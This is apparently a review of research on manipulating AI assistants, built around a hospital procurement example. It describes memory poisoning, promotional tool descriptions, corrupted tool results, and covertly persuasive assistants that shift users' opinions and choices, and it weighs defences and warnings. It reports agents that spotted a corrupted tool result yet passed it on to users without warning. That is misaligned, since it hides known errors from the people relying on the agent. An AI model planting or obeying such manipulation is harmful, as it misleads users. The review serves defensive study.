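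The attack rarely failed because a system didn't save the poison. Graphiti saved nearly all of it but seldom recalled it, because it stores whole episodes and returns only short facts drawn from them. A memory full of harmless conversations weakened the attack in every system. Part of the drop in the last column comes from mixing tasks, since an entry about banking is less relevant to a travel booking. Even so, the attack on Memora affected 45% of runs at least once, though it affected only 5.3% of tasks. The manager's agent would probably be most vulnerable in its first weeks, while its memory is nearly empty.

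The poison also spread to new entries. An agent that recalls a planted entry and acts on it may save a record of what it did, which can carry the same message. With optimised text in A-MEM, such later entries were involved in 63% of the tasks in which the poison resurfaced. A procurement agent could similarly save "recommended A for the surgical ward" and later treat its own note as a precedent. Deleting the original entry would then not be enough. However, the attacks in *MemoryDojo* targeted the agent's actions, so it is unclear how far a slanted opinion would spread.

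### Tool descriptions and tool results

An agent chooses between tools based on the names, descriptions and input lists that suppliers provide. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 258 requests from a standard test, each with one suitable tool, and added a copy of that tool with an edited description. They ran every pair in both orders, because GPT-4.1 used the first of two identical tools 80.2% of the time and the second 13.6%.

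A sentence claiming that the tool was the most effective one for the purpose led GPT-4.1 to use it 4.4 times as often as an otherwise identical tool. When the sentence also urged the model to call the tool whenever possible, the ratio rose to 7.5, so unsupported claims and instructions both influence the model here as well. Combining several edits raised the ratio above 11. Stating that the tool was "actively maintained" alone produced a ratio of 4.3 with GPT-4.1, but only 1.8 with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B.

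In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested ordinary sales language without any commands, and fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance. Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share of choices by 44 percentage points with GPT-5.4-nano and by 43 with GPT-5.4-mini. On task types that Wang had set aside until the analysis was final, the gains were 35 and 31 points. A single superlative worked about as well as a verifiable specification.

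Praise also led to bad choices, but only when a tool's limit was a number. Neither model ever chose a tool that didn't cover the required region or language. When the limit was too small for the task, praise raised nano's wrong choices from 16% to 51% and mini's from 0% to 21%. In the worst case, which involved a 300 MB file, nano chose a praised tool with a 5 MB limit over one with a 2 GB limit 80% of the time. The experiment tested only two small models choosing between two tools. In a less controlled experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also favoured sales language, but less strongly than the other four models.

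Suppliers have a reason to add praise whatever their competitors do. Wang estimates that with two tools and a model like nano, adding praise is worthwhile unless it costs more than the value of 92% of the traffic a supplier would get from an even split. If every supplier does it, their shares become equal again, and each has borne the cost without gaining traffic.

The agent's choice of tool matters to the manager because it determines whose data she sees. If A runs the price-comparison service, the service's description only has to get the agent to call it, because the results can then leave out B's discounts. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tests agents with web search, a second language model and a program that runs code, and counts how often a corrupted result changes an answer that the agent had got right without the tool. Agents sometimes questioned the result and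 even mentioned the correct value in a log that the user may never open, then gave her the corrupted answer without a warning.

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compares agents given accurate tool results, misleading results or no results, with everything else unchanged. Agents that kept receiving misleading results could do worse than agents that received none. Without results, an agent relies on what it learned in training. That includes little about this month's price of a pump, so the procurement agent would be less likely to notice a false result.

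### Comparing the openings

The experiments use different models and count success differently, so their percentages don't rank the openings. The practical differences are clearer.

| Opening | Cost to the attacker | Persistence | Reach | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Cheap to publish, but ranking well may take continued effort. | As long as searches select the page. | Everyone whose question brings it up. | Good if the assistant cites its sources. |
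| Memory entry | One email, page or document that the assistant reads. | Across conversations, but weaker as the memory fills. | Usually one user. | The user can read the entry, but it may not name its source. |
| Tool description | A few sentences, plus a working tool. | As long as the listing stays up. | Every agent that chooses from the list. | Good, since the listing names a supplier. |
| Tool result | Running the service or corrupting its data. | One task, unless the agent saves the result. | Every customer of the service. | Logs can show the result, though the agent's summary may not. |

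In the hospital example, the consultant can use one web page to leave a lasting entry in the memory of every agent that opens it. The influence also becomes harder to trace. If the page disappears during the week, the manager may find only a note in her agent's memory that she prefers A.

### Defences and their costs

One way to separate sources is to mark outside text as untrusted and forbid the assistant to form memories from it. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, this cut GPT-5.5's rate of saving false memories from 99.8% to 4.6%, but the rate fell only to 69.6% for GPT-5.4 and 78.8% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. A system prompt warning that they had automatically refined against attacks brought the rate to 6.2% or less for all six models. But when the attacker adapted the attack text to that warning, the rate for Kimi K2.6 rose from 6.2% to 64.6%.

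The warning didn't stop assistants from saving what users directly asked them to remember. An assistant that follows a strict rule against learning from documents, however, can't remember a real delivery date from a supplier's letter. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes this as a general conflict: saving and recalling more information makes agents better at long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

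Labels that show where text comes from help some models resist manipulation. In Wang's less controlled experiment, a "Sponsored" label reduced the promoted tool's share of choices by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of five models, but hardly at all in DeepSeek-V3. Most models still favoured the promoted tool. A label is easy to add, but it depends on someone declaring the sponsorship, which a consultant writing under a false name won't do. In memory, the system would also have to keep the label each time it rewrites or summarises an entry.

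Wang found a more dependable remedy for tool descriptions. When the listing showed limits in separate fields and left out the sales text, nano chose the capable tool 88% of the time, up from 49%. The listing's operator would have to check the fields, since suppliers can enter false numbers. Warning the agent that some tools were commercial partners changed the choices of only one model in five. *Don't Blindly Trust It* also reports that sceptical instructions helped only modestly against misleading tool results.

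Memory entries can be checked when the assistant saves them or when it recalls them. Torres and colleagues combined a stricter policy on what to save with a check of each entry on recall. They report that this greatly reduced successful attacks and made the agent only slightly less useful. Both checks look for signs of manipulation, so they may miss a plain false fact. The manager could also read the entries herself, but she might not notice that "prefers supplier A for its alarms" was planted, because it looks like something she could have said.

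A separate model can check the finished answer for manipulation. Yang, Liu and colleagues gave one a policy written to recognise Ghostwriter, and it flagged 80.5% of the manipulated answers and 1.4% of the ordinary ones. Each check took about 0.45 seconds and cost about a tenth of a cent. Most of the burden would come from false alarms. If one answer in 1,000 were manipulated, someone would have to investigate about 15 flagged answers in every 1,000, and about 14 of those would be ordinary. The check might also miss an attack that worked differently.

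## Experiments on how far a slanted assistant moves opinions

In the experiments with people, researchers slant an assistant themselves, usually with a hidden instruction, then have volunteers use it and ask for their opinions. This tests only *d*, the last link of the chain, and most studies don't fully measure even that, because they record survey answers instead of choices.

The hidden instruction stands in for upstream manipulation, such as poisoning training data or planting a memory, but it probably produces a stronger slant than most of those methods would. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) deliberately used a model that strongly favoured one side, to learn how such a model could affect its users. Raters judged that 86% of the full sentences it suggested supported the intended side. The researchers had also tried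 fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned models did not reliably produce the intended opinion. A weaker slant that only changes the assistant's answer when the options are nearly equal might move people much less.

Participants also use the assistant for the first time in a paid study, so they have had no chance to build trust in it. This may make it less influential than an assistant they use every day. On the other hand, their answers have no consequences for them, so they have little reason to check what it tells them.

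### Writing with a slanted assistant

Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, an older OpenAI model that the researchers had instructed, in a hidden prompt, to argue for or against social media. In early trials the model tended to agree with writers who argued the opposite case, so the researchers repeated the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence.

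Writers with a favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and a critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided writers. The assistants shifted the posts by about 0.5 standard deviations (the usual spread of answers between people) and the survey answers by only 0.22 and 0.19. People wrote more slanted text than they would later endorse, which matters if others read it. If the hospital's purchasing manager drafts a memo to her board with a slanted assistant, the memo may favour supplier A more than she does.

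Some participants may have accepted the model's suggestions just to finish sooner, and those who wrote fastest were the most affected. But people who spent four to six minutes on the post also differed clearly from the unaided writers, and on average participants wrote 63% of their sentences without the model's help.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) extended this work in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*), which reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants in total. Dolan (2026) describes both experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

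In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote unaided, while others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing and could accept them by pressing a key. Another group read a fixed list of the model's arguments for testing before writing. On a five-point scale, people who used the slanted assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote unaided. The fixed list moved opinions less, so something about receiving the arguments while writing made them more influential.

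The other experiment, with 1,097 people, covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers asked for participants' opinions weeks before the writing task so they could measure how far each person moved. The suggestions, now from GPT-4, leaned liberal on the death penalty and modified organisms and conservative on the other two subjects. People who wrote with the assistant moved towards its side, while those who wrote unaided did not. A general drift towards liberal or conservative answers could not explain this result, because the assistant pushed in both directions.

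The shift also appeared among people who accepted none of the suggested text, about 30% of those with the assistant in the testing experiment. Self-selection usually makes a comparison less reliable, but here it may have made the shift look smaller. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the model accepted fewer suggestions, so the group that accepted none probably started out further from the assistant's position than average.

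Few participants noticed the slant. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of participants given the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". In the 2023 experiment, only 10% of people noticed the imbalance when the model agreed with them, compared with 30% when it contradicted them. The people least likely to notice the slant, however, also had the least room to move towards the model's view.

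### Why the warnings failed

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote, and others afterwards. Neither group's opinions shifted less than those of people who received no warning. The researchers had expected the warnings to help, because similar ones have protected people against misinformation.

The result rules out a large benefit from these warnings but not a small one. There were at least four conditions, with fewer than 280 people in each on average, so a warning that cut the shift by a tenth of a point would be hard to detect. The wording may matter too. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, the warnings were about the assistant's bias. Science News compares one of them to the standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes,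 while Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* describes a warning about misinformation. A reader warned about mistakes will look for false statements, and a slanted essay may contain none. A reader who knows which side the assistant favours can at least look for what it has left out.

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the mechanism, and she offered three candidates. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, because a mismatch is uncomfortable. They may infer their opinions from their own words, as an observer would. Or the assistant's arguments may be the ones that come to mind when they answer the survey. Under the first two explanations, a warning might fail because people have already committed themselves to the words, even if they learn where the words came from. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning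 would work better beside each suggestion. The next section covers experiments on advice in which some other interventions reduced an assistant's influence.

### Reading summaries and search results

An assistant can also move opinions when nobody has slanted it. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, using the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the Third World Liberation Front student protests of 1968, two events that many readers would know little about. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports that 1,912 participants read either an ordinary summary of the events by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, or the Wikipedia entries on them. Other participants read summaries that the researchers had prompted the model to give a liberal or conservative slant.

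Readers of the ordinary summaries and readers of the liberal version both gave more liberal opinions about the events than readers of Wikipedia did. The conservative version moved opinions the other way, but the effect was statistically significant only among conservatives. Karell described the shift produced by the ordinary summaries as slight, roughly from a moderate stance to a somewhat liberal one. He also pointed out that accurate information can have this effect through framing and selection.

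The comparison doesn't show that the model is biased in an absolute sense, because Wikipedia has its own framing. But an untouched assistant is not a neutral baseline for judging manipulation. If supplier A's consultant succeeds and the manager's opinion of A rises, the untouched assistant might have caused part of that rise anyway.

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), an August preprint that has not been peer reviewed, comes closest to the case of a planted web page. Its participants used AI-supported search to learn about ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates instead of picking one. The researchers randomly varied whether the results favoured or opposed the system, and whether the assistant's tone was neutral or flattering. The slant of the results had a strong effect on attitudes, and flattery had a smaller, separate effect. Every participant saw slanted results,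 so the effect of slant was measured between groups pushed in opposite directions. The shift relative to a balanced search is probably smaller.

People who already knew about ranked-choice voting were less affected by both the slant and the flattery. As expected, people who believed that machines are generally objective were more affected by the slant. Surprisingly, those who said they trusted AI were less affected, which complicates the premise that the most trusting users are the easiest to influence. Perhaps frequent users trust assistants and have also learned their weaknesses, but this is a guess.

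### Conversations with an opinionated model

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) had people talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes on whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The 616 participants, chosen to match the UK population by sex and political affiliation, rated their opinion from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far) before and after. The researchers told the model to hold one of the two positions or gave it no position, but never told it to persuade anyone. A control group recorded a short statement of their own views instead of talking to the model.

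The model with the assigned position that feminism has not gone far enough moved opinions 0.96 points in that direction relative to the control group. The model with the opposite position moved them 0.38 points towards "too far". The model with no assigned position moved them 0.37 points towards "not far enough", so it seems to have already leaned that way.

Frantzi and colleagues conclude that a model argues better for positions it already leans towards. When the model argued that feminism has gone too far, it changed the subject more often and addressed the reasons of only 24.5% of the people who disagreed, compared with 82.7% when it argued the opposite position. Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge that good arguments for "too far" may be scarcer, or that some participants may have found it socially easier to move towards the feminist side.

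For an adversary, however, the relevant comparison is with the untouched assistant. Compared with the model with no assigned position, the "not far enough" instruction added 0.96 − 0.37 = 0.59 points, and the "too far" instruction added 0.38 + 0.37 = 0.75. The instruction that went against the model's leaning changed the outcome at least as much as the one that went with it. These differences are rough, since the regression compared each group only with the control group, but they suggest that an experiment without an ordinary assistant for comparison can overstate a manipulation's effect in one direction and understate it in the other.

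The model was also sycophantic (it validated people and avoided really challenging them) in 87% to 98% of conversations. Sycophancy wasn't measurably associated with how far opinions moved, though people found a sycophantic model more persuasive. The ranked-choice voting experiment did find an effect of flattery, and its evidence on this point is better because the researchers assigned the tone at random. Frantzi and colleagues could only compare the many sycophantic conversations with the few that weren't.

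Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, got a very different result. They had 266 Americans each consider one of 50 controversial questions, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some participants debated the question for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which took the opposite side. For others, the model also had information about their background and opinions. A control group read a written statement of the opposing view and could search the web.

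The researchers measured how far each person moved on a five-point scale. People who debated the standard chatbot moved 0.12 points more than the control group (*p* = 0.48), and those who debated the personalised one moved 0.18 points more (*p* = 0.34). Neither difference was statistically significant. The chatbot moved 1.19 points on average, or 1.48 when it had personal information, usually towards the participant's opinion.

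This is real evidence against the idea that any opinionated chatbot will win people over, but it doesn't contradict the other experiments as directly as it seems to. The control group also met an opposing argument written by a language model, so the study measures what debate adds to reading. Its measure also ignores direction, because it counts the size of each change whichever way it went. Someone who hardened against the model would count as much as someone who gave in. And the groups were small, with between 82 and 84 people each after exclusions. (The paper gives the total as 259, but the groups add up to 249.) The standard error of the first estimate is 0.174, which gives a 95% confidence interval of

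0.12 ± 1.96 × 0.174 ≈ −0.22 to 0.46

An effect of almost half a point lies just inside that range.

An assistant that drops its position when the user objects, as this model did, is no longer slanted by the end of the conversation. Jakesch and colleagues had the same problem and solved it by repeating the instruction. It is an open question whether a slant planted in training would hold up better than one from a prompt when users object, and *d* depends on the answer.

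### Comparing the effects

For comparison, 4,088 Americans in *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) discussed either policy proposals or travel with one of six leading models that nobody had slanted. Individual opinions on US political questions changed by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and those on AI policy by 1.30. Like Jiang and colleagues' figures, these averages ignore direction, so they include people who wavered for no particular reason.

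| Study | What participants did | Sample | Outcome scale | Size of effect | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Wrote a post with slanted suggestions | 1,506 | Yes, no or undecided | 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations | Measured in the same session |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Wrote an essay with slanted suggestions | 2,582 | 1 to 5 | Nearly 0.5 points | Short-term only |
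| Shu and colleagues | Read an ordinary or slanted summary, or Wikipedia | 1,912 | Liberal to conservative opinions | Slight for ordinary summaries | Measured after reading |
| *AI-Supported Information Seeking* | Searched with a slanted assistant | Four random groups | Attitude to ranked-choice voting | Strong, by its own description | Measured after searching |
| Frantzi and colleagues | Talked with a model that held a position | 616 | 0 to 10 | 0.96 and 0.38 points; 0.37 with no position | Measured straight after |
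| Jiang and colleagues | Debated a model that disagreed | 266 | 1 to 5 | 0.12 and 0.18 points beyond control, ignoring direction; not significant | Measured straight after |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Discussed policy with an unslanted model | 4,088 | 0 to 10 | 0.94 and 1.30 points, ignoring direction | Measured straight after |

A shift of half a point on a scale spanning four points is about 12% of the scale, and Frantzi and colleagues' two instructed shifts are about 10% and 4%. Figures that ignore the direction of change shouldn't be ranked with these. By that kind of measure, Jiang and colleagues' control group changed by 0.75 points, or 19% of the scale, after only reading and reflecting.

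Secrecy is the most obvious explanation for the remaining differences, but it can't be the whole explanation. People in a debate know that their opponent is trying to change their minds, whereas most people with a slanted writing assistant didn't notice the slant. In the voice experiment, however, the model stated its position openly and still moved people by almost a point. When it argued that feminism has not gone far enough, it had a larger effect on people who had disagreed at the start.

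Who produces the arguments may matter more. Someone using a slanted writing assistant writes an essay that includes, or at least responds to, the assistant's case, while someone debating a chatbot spends ten minutes arguing her own side. If people come to believe what they write, as two of Williams-Ceci's explanations assume, the same process would move the writer towards the assistant's view and keep the debater at her original one. This would explain why one experiment found a half-point shift and the other a near-zero one, though neither experiment tested it. A direct test would have people use the same slanted model on the same question, some as a writing aid and others as an opponent.

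Familiarity with the subject seems to reduce the effect without removing it. Prior knowledge protected people in the ranked-choice voting experiment, and Jakesch and colleagues chose social media partly because few people have entrenched views on it. Yet Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that opinions shifted even on the death penalty, which most Americans have heard argued many times. Nearly everyone would be unfamiliar with infusion pumps, but a purchasing manager who has bought them for ten years might resist a slant that would persuade a newcomer.

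### From a survey answer to a lasting belief

A person who changes her answer minutes after a task may have changed her mind, but she may also be repeating the arguments she has just read or giving the answer she thinks the researchers want. Jakesch and colleagues found that only about 14% of participants suspected that the study concerned the assistant's effect on opinions. This makes deliberate compliance unlikely as the main explanation, but it doesn't show that the new opinions would last until the following week.

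Williams-Ceci's explanations could lead to different predictions about how long the shift in opinion lasts. It should fade if the assistant's arguments are merely fresh in people's minds, but could last longer if people have revised their idea of what they believe. Her team's second experiment left a gap of weeks between the first survey and the writing task. A similar gap between the task and a final survey would have shown whether the shift lasted. Frantzi and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which a single conversation with GPT-4 Turbo durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. But the model was arguing against those beliefs, and the effect of a quiet slant might not last as long.

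Durability also determines whether small effects add up, as Karell suggests they could for people who consult chatbots often. Suppose every conversation moves an opinion by *s* points, and a share *r* of the accumulated shift remains by the time of the next one. After many conversations, the total approaches

*s* / (1 − *r*)

If each conversation adds 0.1 points and 20% of the shift survives from one to the next, the total levels off at 0.125 points. If 90% survives, it levels off at 1 point. Small shifts that mostly last can therefore add up to more than the half-point shift from a single session, if that shift fades completely. This assumes that the tenth conversation is as influential as the first and that the person hears nothing from the other side in between. Both assumptions probably exaggerate the total.

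No study in the table exposed people to the same slant over many sessions. The nearest evidence is about perception and comes from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. People judged 300 times whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and each time they saw a biased AI's answer. The paper reports that they changed their answer in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed, and that the interaction increased their own bias. Judging faces is very different from holding a political opinion, and the 300 judgements are closer to one long session than to months of use.

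Even a lasting shift in opinion need not change a decision. An average shift of half a point could mean that half the participants moved by one point, from "not sure" to leaning yes, or that one in eight went all the way from no to yes. These two outcomes would affect a vote very differently. Mor Naaman, the senior researcher on the *Science Advances* paper, told Science News that swinging an election could take only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania, but that figure describes how close elections can be. The experiment did not measure votes, and a person may have months of news, advertisements and conversations between using an assistant and voting that could reverse the shift.

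The hospital's purchasing manager may ask about pumps in the morning and sign the order that afternoon, so even a shift in her opinion that would have vanished by the weekend can affect the purchase.

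## Experiments on advice, approvals and warnings

A purchasing manager may ask an assistant which pumps to buy, or may approve an order that an agent has drafted. Experiments on advice come closer to her situation than the experiments on writing and debate, which ended with a survey rather than a decision. Some of the advice experiments also test whether a warning would protect her.

### Everyday advice with a hidden incentive

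*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary requests for advice. The 1,035 participants, from the United States and the United Kingdom, each picked a question such as "Should I start investing?" and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. Before and after the conversation, they rated their belief in a related statement on a slider from 0 to 100. One such statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial even if the investments are risky.

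The researchers randomly assigned people to six versions of the assistant. Four had a hidden incentive and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Two of these had a harmful incentive, such as commercial gain at the user's expense, and two had an incentive meant to benefit the user. The other two versions had no hidden incentive. Three of the six versions also drew on a profile of the participant.

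Beliefs moved by 15.7 points on average, but this figure doesn't measure the effect of manipulation, because it covers all six versions, including the two without an incentive, and ignores the direction of the change. The paper also gives a standardised effect of 0.148 and a standard deviation of 22.4, which together imply a net movement of only about 3 points. Harmful and beneficial incentives may partly cancel out in that net figure.

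The direction in which people's beliefs moved is better evidence. A harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that someone would move towards the harmful belief. If 40% of people would have moved that way without the incentive, doubling the odds would raise the share to about 57%, not 80%.

Shen and colleagues then tested whether language models could use the conversation, the statement and the first rating to predict each person's change. Four models' predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46, where 1 would be perfect. GPT-4o did best, with an average error of 14.3 points, but this was only modestly better than predicting no change for every participant, which would have given an average error of 15.7 points. Two of the other models did slightly worse than that no-change baseline when they had only the conversation. Adding people's demographics and personality scores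 didn't consistently help.

Of nine scores taken from earlier work on detecting manipulation, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated with the size of the change, and only weakly (0.137). A filter that looks for manipulative language may therefore flag conversations that don't influence anyone and miss subtler ones that do.

### When the incentive changes the choice

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people made hypothetical choices between one good option and three harmful ones, such as an excessive or non-existent product, and rated the options before and after talking to an assistant. In financial scenarios, 61.4% of choices shifted to a harmful option after a conversation with a covertly manipulative assistant, compared with 28.3% after a neutral one. (The abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, so the gap is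 between about 26 and 33 points.) In emotional scenarios, such as how to handle a conflict, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. Giving the assistant a list of established psychological tactics did not increase the harmful shifts, so an adversary may need to plant only a goal and let the model work out how to pursue it.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers each pick a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. A random fifth of the books on offer counted as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored, averaged across participants, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

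| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with sponsored books first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with a model instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with a model instructed to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

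A random fifth of the books were sponsored, so people using an unslanted assistant would choose one about 20% of the time. Covert persuasion raised this by about 21 percentage points, twice the value of *d* assumed in the hospital example. But choosing a free novel takes little thought, and a hospital would normally compare pumps more carefully. The slant also came from a direct instruction, as in the writing experiments.

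The models rarely invented facts. They described sponsored books at greater length and more warmly, and described the others flatly or with caveats. People were more likely to pick a sponsored book when the model did more to play down the alternatives. This is only a correlation, since the models chose their own tactics, but it suggests that supplier A's consultant could gain more from playing down B than from praising A. Das and colleagues likewise found criticism easier to plant than praise.

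After choosing, participants could swap the book for one dollar. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models created real conviction. This test is weak, however, because most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so few of them can have cared much about their choice. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups, or roughly a seventh.

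### Disclosures during a conversation

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested whether an interface could protect people while an assistant was manipulating them. They adapted the harmful assistant from Shen and colleagues' experiment, ran it on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and had 488 people ask it for advice. About half used an ordinary chat window. The rest used DISARM, which interrupted them after the assistant's third reply with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative.

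From then on, DISARM added a tag under each manipulative reply to name the kind of pressure it used: emotional, cognitive or social. Anyone who clicked on a reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the incentive it might serve. A summary tracked the tactics and possible incentives across the whole conversation.

Beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the assistant's goal on a 100-point scale in the ordinary window, and 3.3 points with DISARM. After adjusting for the topic of conversation, the researchers estimated the difference at 12.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.9 to 16.3. The 15.3 points is a different measure from the 15.7 that Shen and colleagues report, because it counts movement away from the assistant's goal as negative, while theirs ignores direction. Smith and colleagues also used the eight statements that had moved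 people most in the earlier experiment, and steered participants to topics on which they were unsure. Both decisions probably made the shift larger than it would be for a typical question.

The experiment had no group with an honest assistant, so it can't show whether DISARM helped people tell good advice from bad or made them discount all advice. Some participants may also have taken the labels as a hint about the answer the researchers expected. Everyone in the DISARM group had the notice, tags, explanations and summary together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of each.

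People with DISARM rarely confronted the assistant. They questioned its motives in only 4.6% of their messages, and more often argued with its claims or asked for other options. In 40.5% of their messages they carried on without any resistance. Their opinion of the assistant fell further than their willingness to act on its advice. The difference was 0.85 standard deviations for how ethical they thought the assistant was and 0.52 for their intention to follow at least some of its suggestions.

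### A short warning beforehand

Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a much simpler approach in their September preprint, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Before a conversation, some participants read a few sentences explaining that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. All participants then talked to a model instructed to change their minds.

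In the first study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. A third group in the second study also read a sentence stating which answer the model would argue for. Across both studies, the warnings reduced the change in attitudes by 48.1% (95% confidence interval: 36.8% to 59.5%).

The percentage makes the effect sound larger than it was in points. The pooled reduction was 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, because people in the first study moved little even without a warning. But the percentage may also understate the protection. The model usually argued against a participant's starting position, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time anyway. Some of the movement in the unwarned group was probably this drift, which no warning could prevent.

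Trust in generative AI didn't fall measurably among people who had read a warning. That is encouraging, but the studies didn't test whether they would still accept good advice from a model that wasn't set up to persuade them.

### Why some warnings helped

The warnings in the autocomplete experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues made no measurable difference, and the labels on sponsored books made little.

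| Study | What people learned | When | Where the slant appeared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | The assistant is, or was, biased | Before or after writing | Suggested text for their own essay | No measurable reduction |
| Orchinik and Rand | Models may have motives; for some, also the direction | Before the conversation | A chatbot's arguments | Shift cut by about half |
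| Smith and colleagues | The tactic and the hidden incentive | During the conversation | A chatbot's advice | 3.3 points instead of 15.3 |
| Salvi and colleagues | Some products are promoted, and which ones | Before and during shopping | Descriptions of books | 55.5% instead of 61.2%, not significant |

None of the four studies tested whether timing explains the results, because none gave the same warning to one group before a conversation and to another during it. The largest reduction came from disclosures during the conversation, but Orchinik and Rand's warning, which came beforehand like one of the autocomplete warnings, also worked.

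Orchinik and Rand tested whether a more specific warning works better. In their second study, a general warning reduced the change in attitudes by 3.2 points, and one that also named the model's aim reduced it by 3.5. The difference was not significant (*p* = 0.86), but this doesn't prove that the two are equally good, because the reported test implies a margin of error of about 3 points either way, nearly as large as the effect of the warnings. DISARM was more specific than either because it pointed to individual phrases, but Smith and colleagues didn't compare it with a vaguer version.

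Vague wording probably doesn't explain why the autocomplete warnings failed, either. Mor Naaman said to Scientific American that the researchers had told people "the AI is going to be (or was) biased", which is at least as direct as Orchinik and Rand's general warning.

A third possibility is that people can use a warning only if they can see what it refers to. When a chatbot argues for a position, a forewarned reader can discount its claims. An autocomplete suggestion would be harder to discount because it becomes part of the writer's own essay, and its slant lies in which argument it continues. According to Dolan, most participants completely disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking or their arguments, and people who believe they weren't influenced have no reason to correct for it. This explanation is plausible but untested. Salvi and colleagues could have tested part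 of it by warning some of the people who talked to the covert persuader, but they warned only people whose model was persuading openly.

The results for book choices need a different interpretation. The warned and unwarned groups took part about two weeks apart, and the figures are compatible with anything from a slight increase in choices of sponsored books to a drop of about 12 points. More importantly, the sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were as good as the others, and taking one despite the label may have been sensible. Salvi and colleagues suggest instead that people noticed the labels but didn't realise that the model's arguments were slanted too. A test with sponsored products that were clearly worse could distinguish between the two explanations.

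### What a disclosure tool would have to know

Before each reply, the assistant wrote a plan that stated which tactic and incentive it would use, and DISARM took its labels from that plan. No tool would have this advantage against an outsider. Smith and colleagues gave DISARM the plan so that they could test the disclosures separately from detection.

They also tried to detect the tactics from the text alone, but gave up. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies, and a language model labelled the same replies. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, the two researchers' agreement with each other was 0.35 to 0.49, and the model's agreement with them was 0.01 to 0.11. If trained readers agree only moderately on which replies are manipulative, it is hard to collect the examples needed to train a better detector.

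If an outsider planted the slant in a memory entry or web page, a tool could show the user that text, but if the slant is in the model's weights, there is no such text to show. The assistant may also have no plan to reveal, because a model that learned to favour A from hundreds of comments could do so without internally representing A's consultant as a client.

For a comparison like the purchasing manager's, a tool might be able to check the advice without knowing who the attacker is. It could swap the suppliers' names, ask again and warn her if the assistant still recommended the same name. This would catch a preference for a brand, but not the regular omission of B's discounts when the assistant gathers the facts itself. None of the studies of warnings tested such a check.

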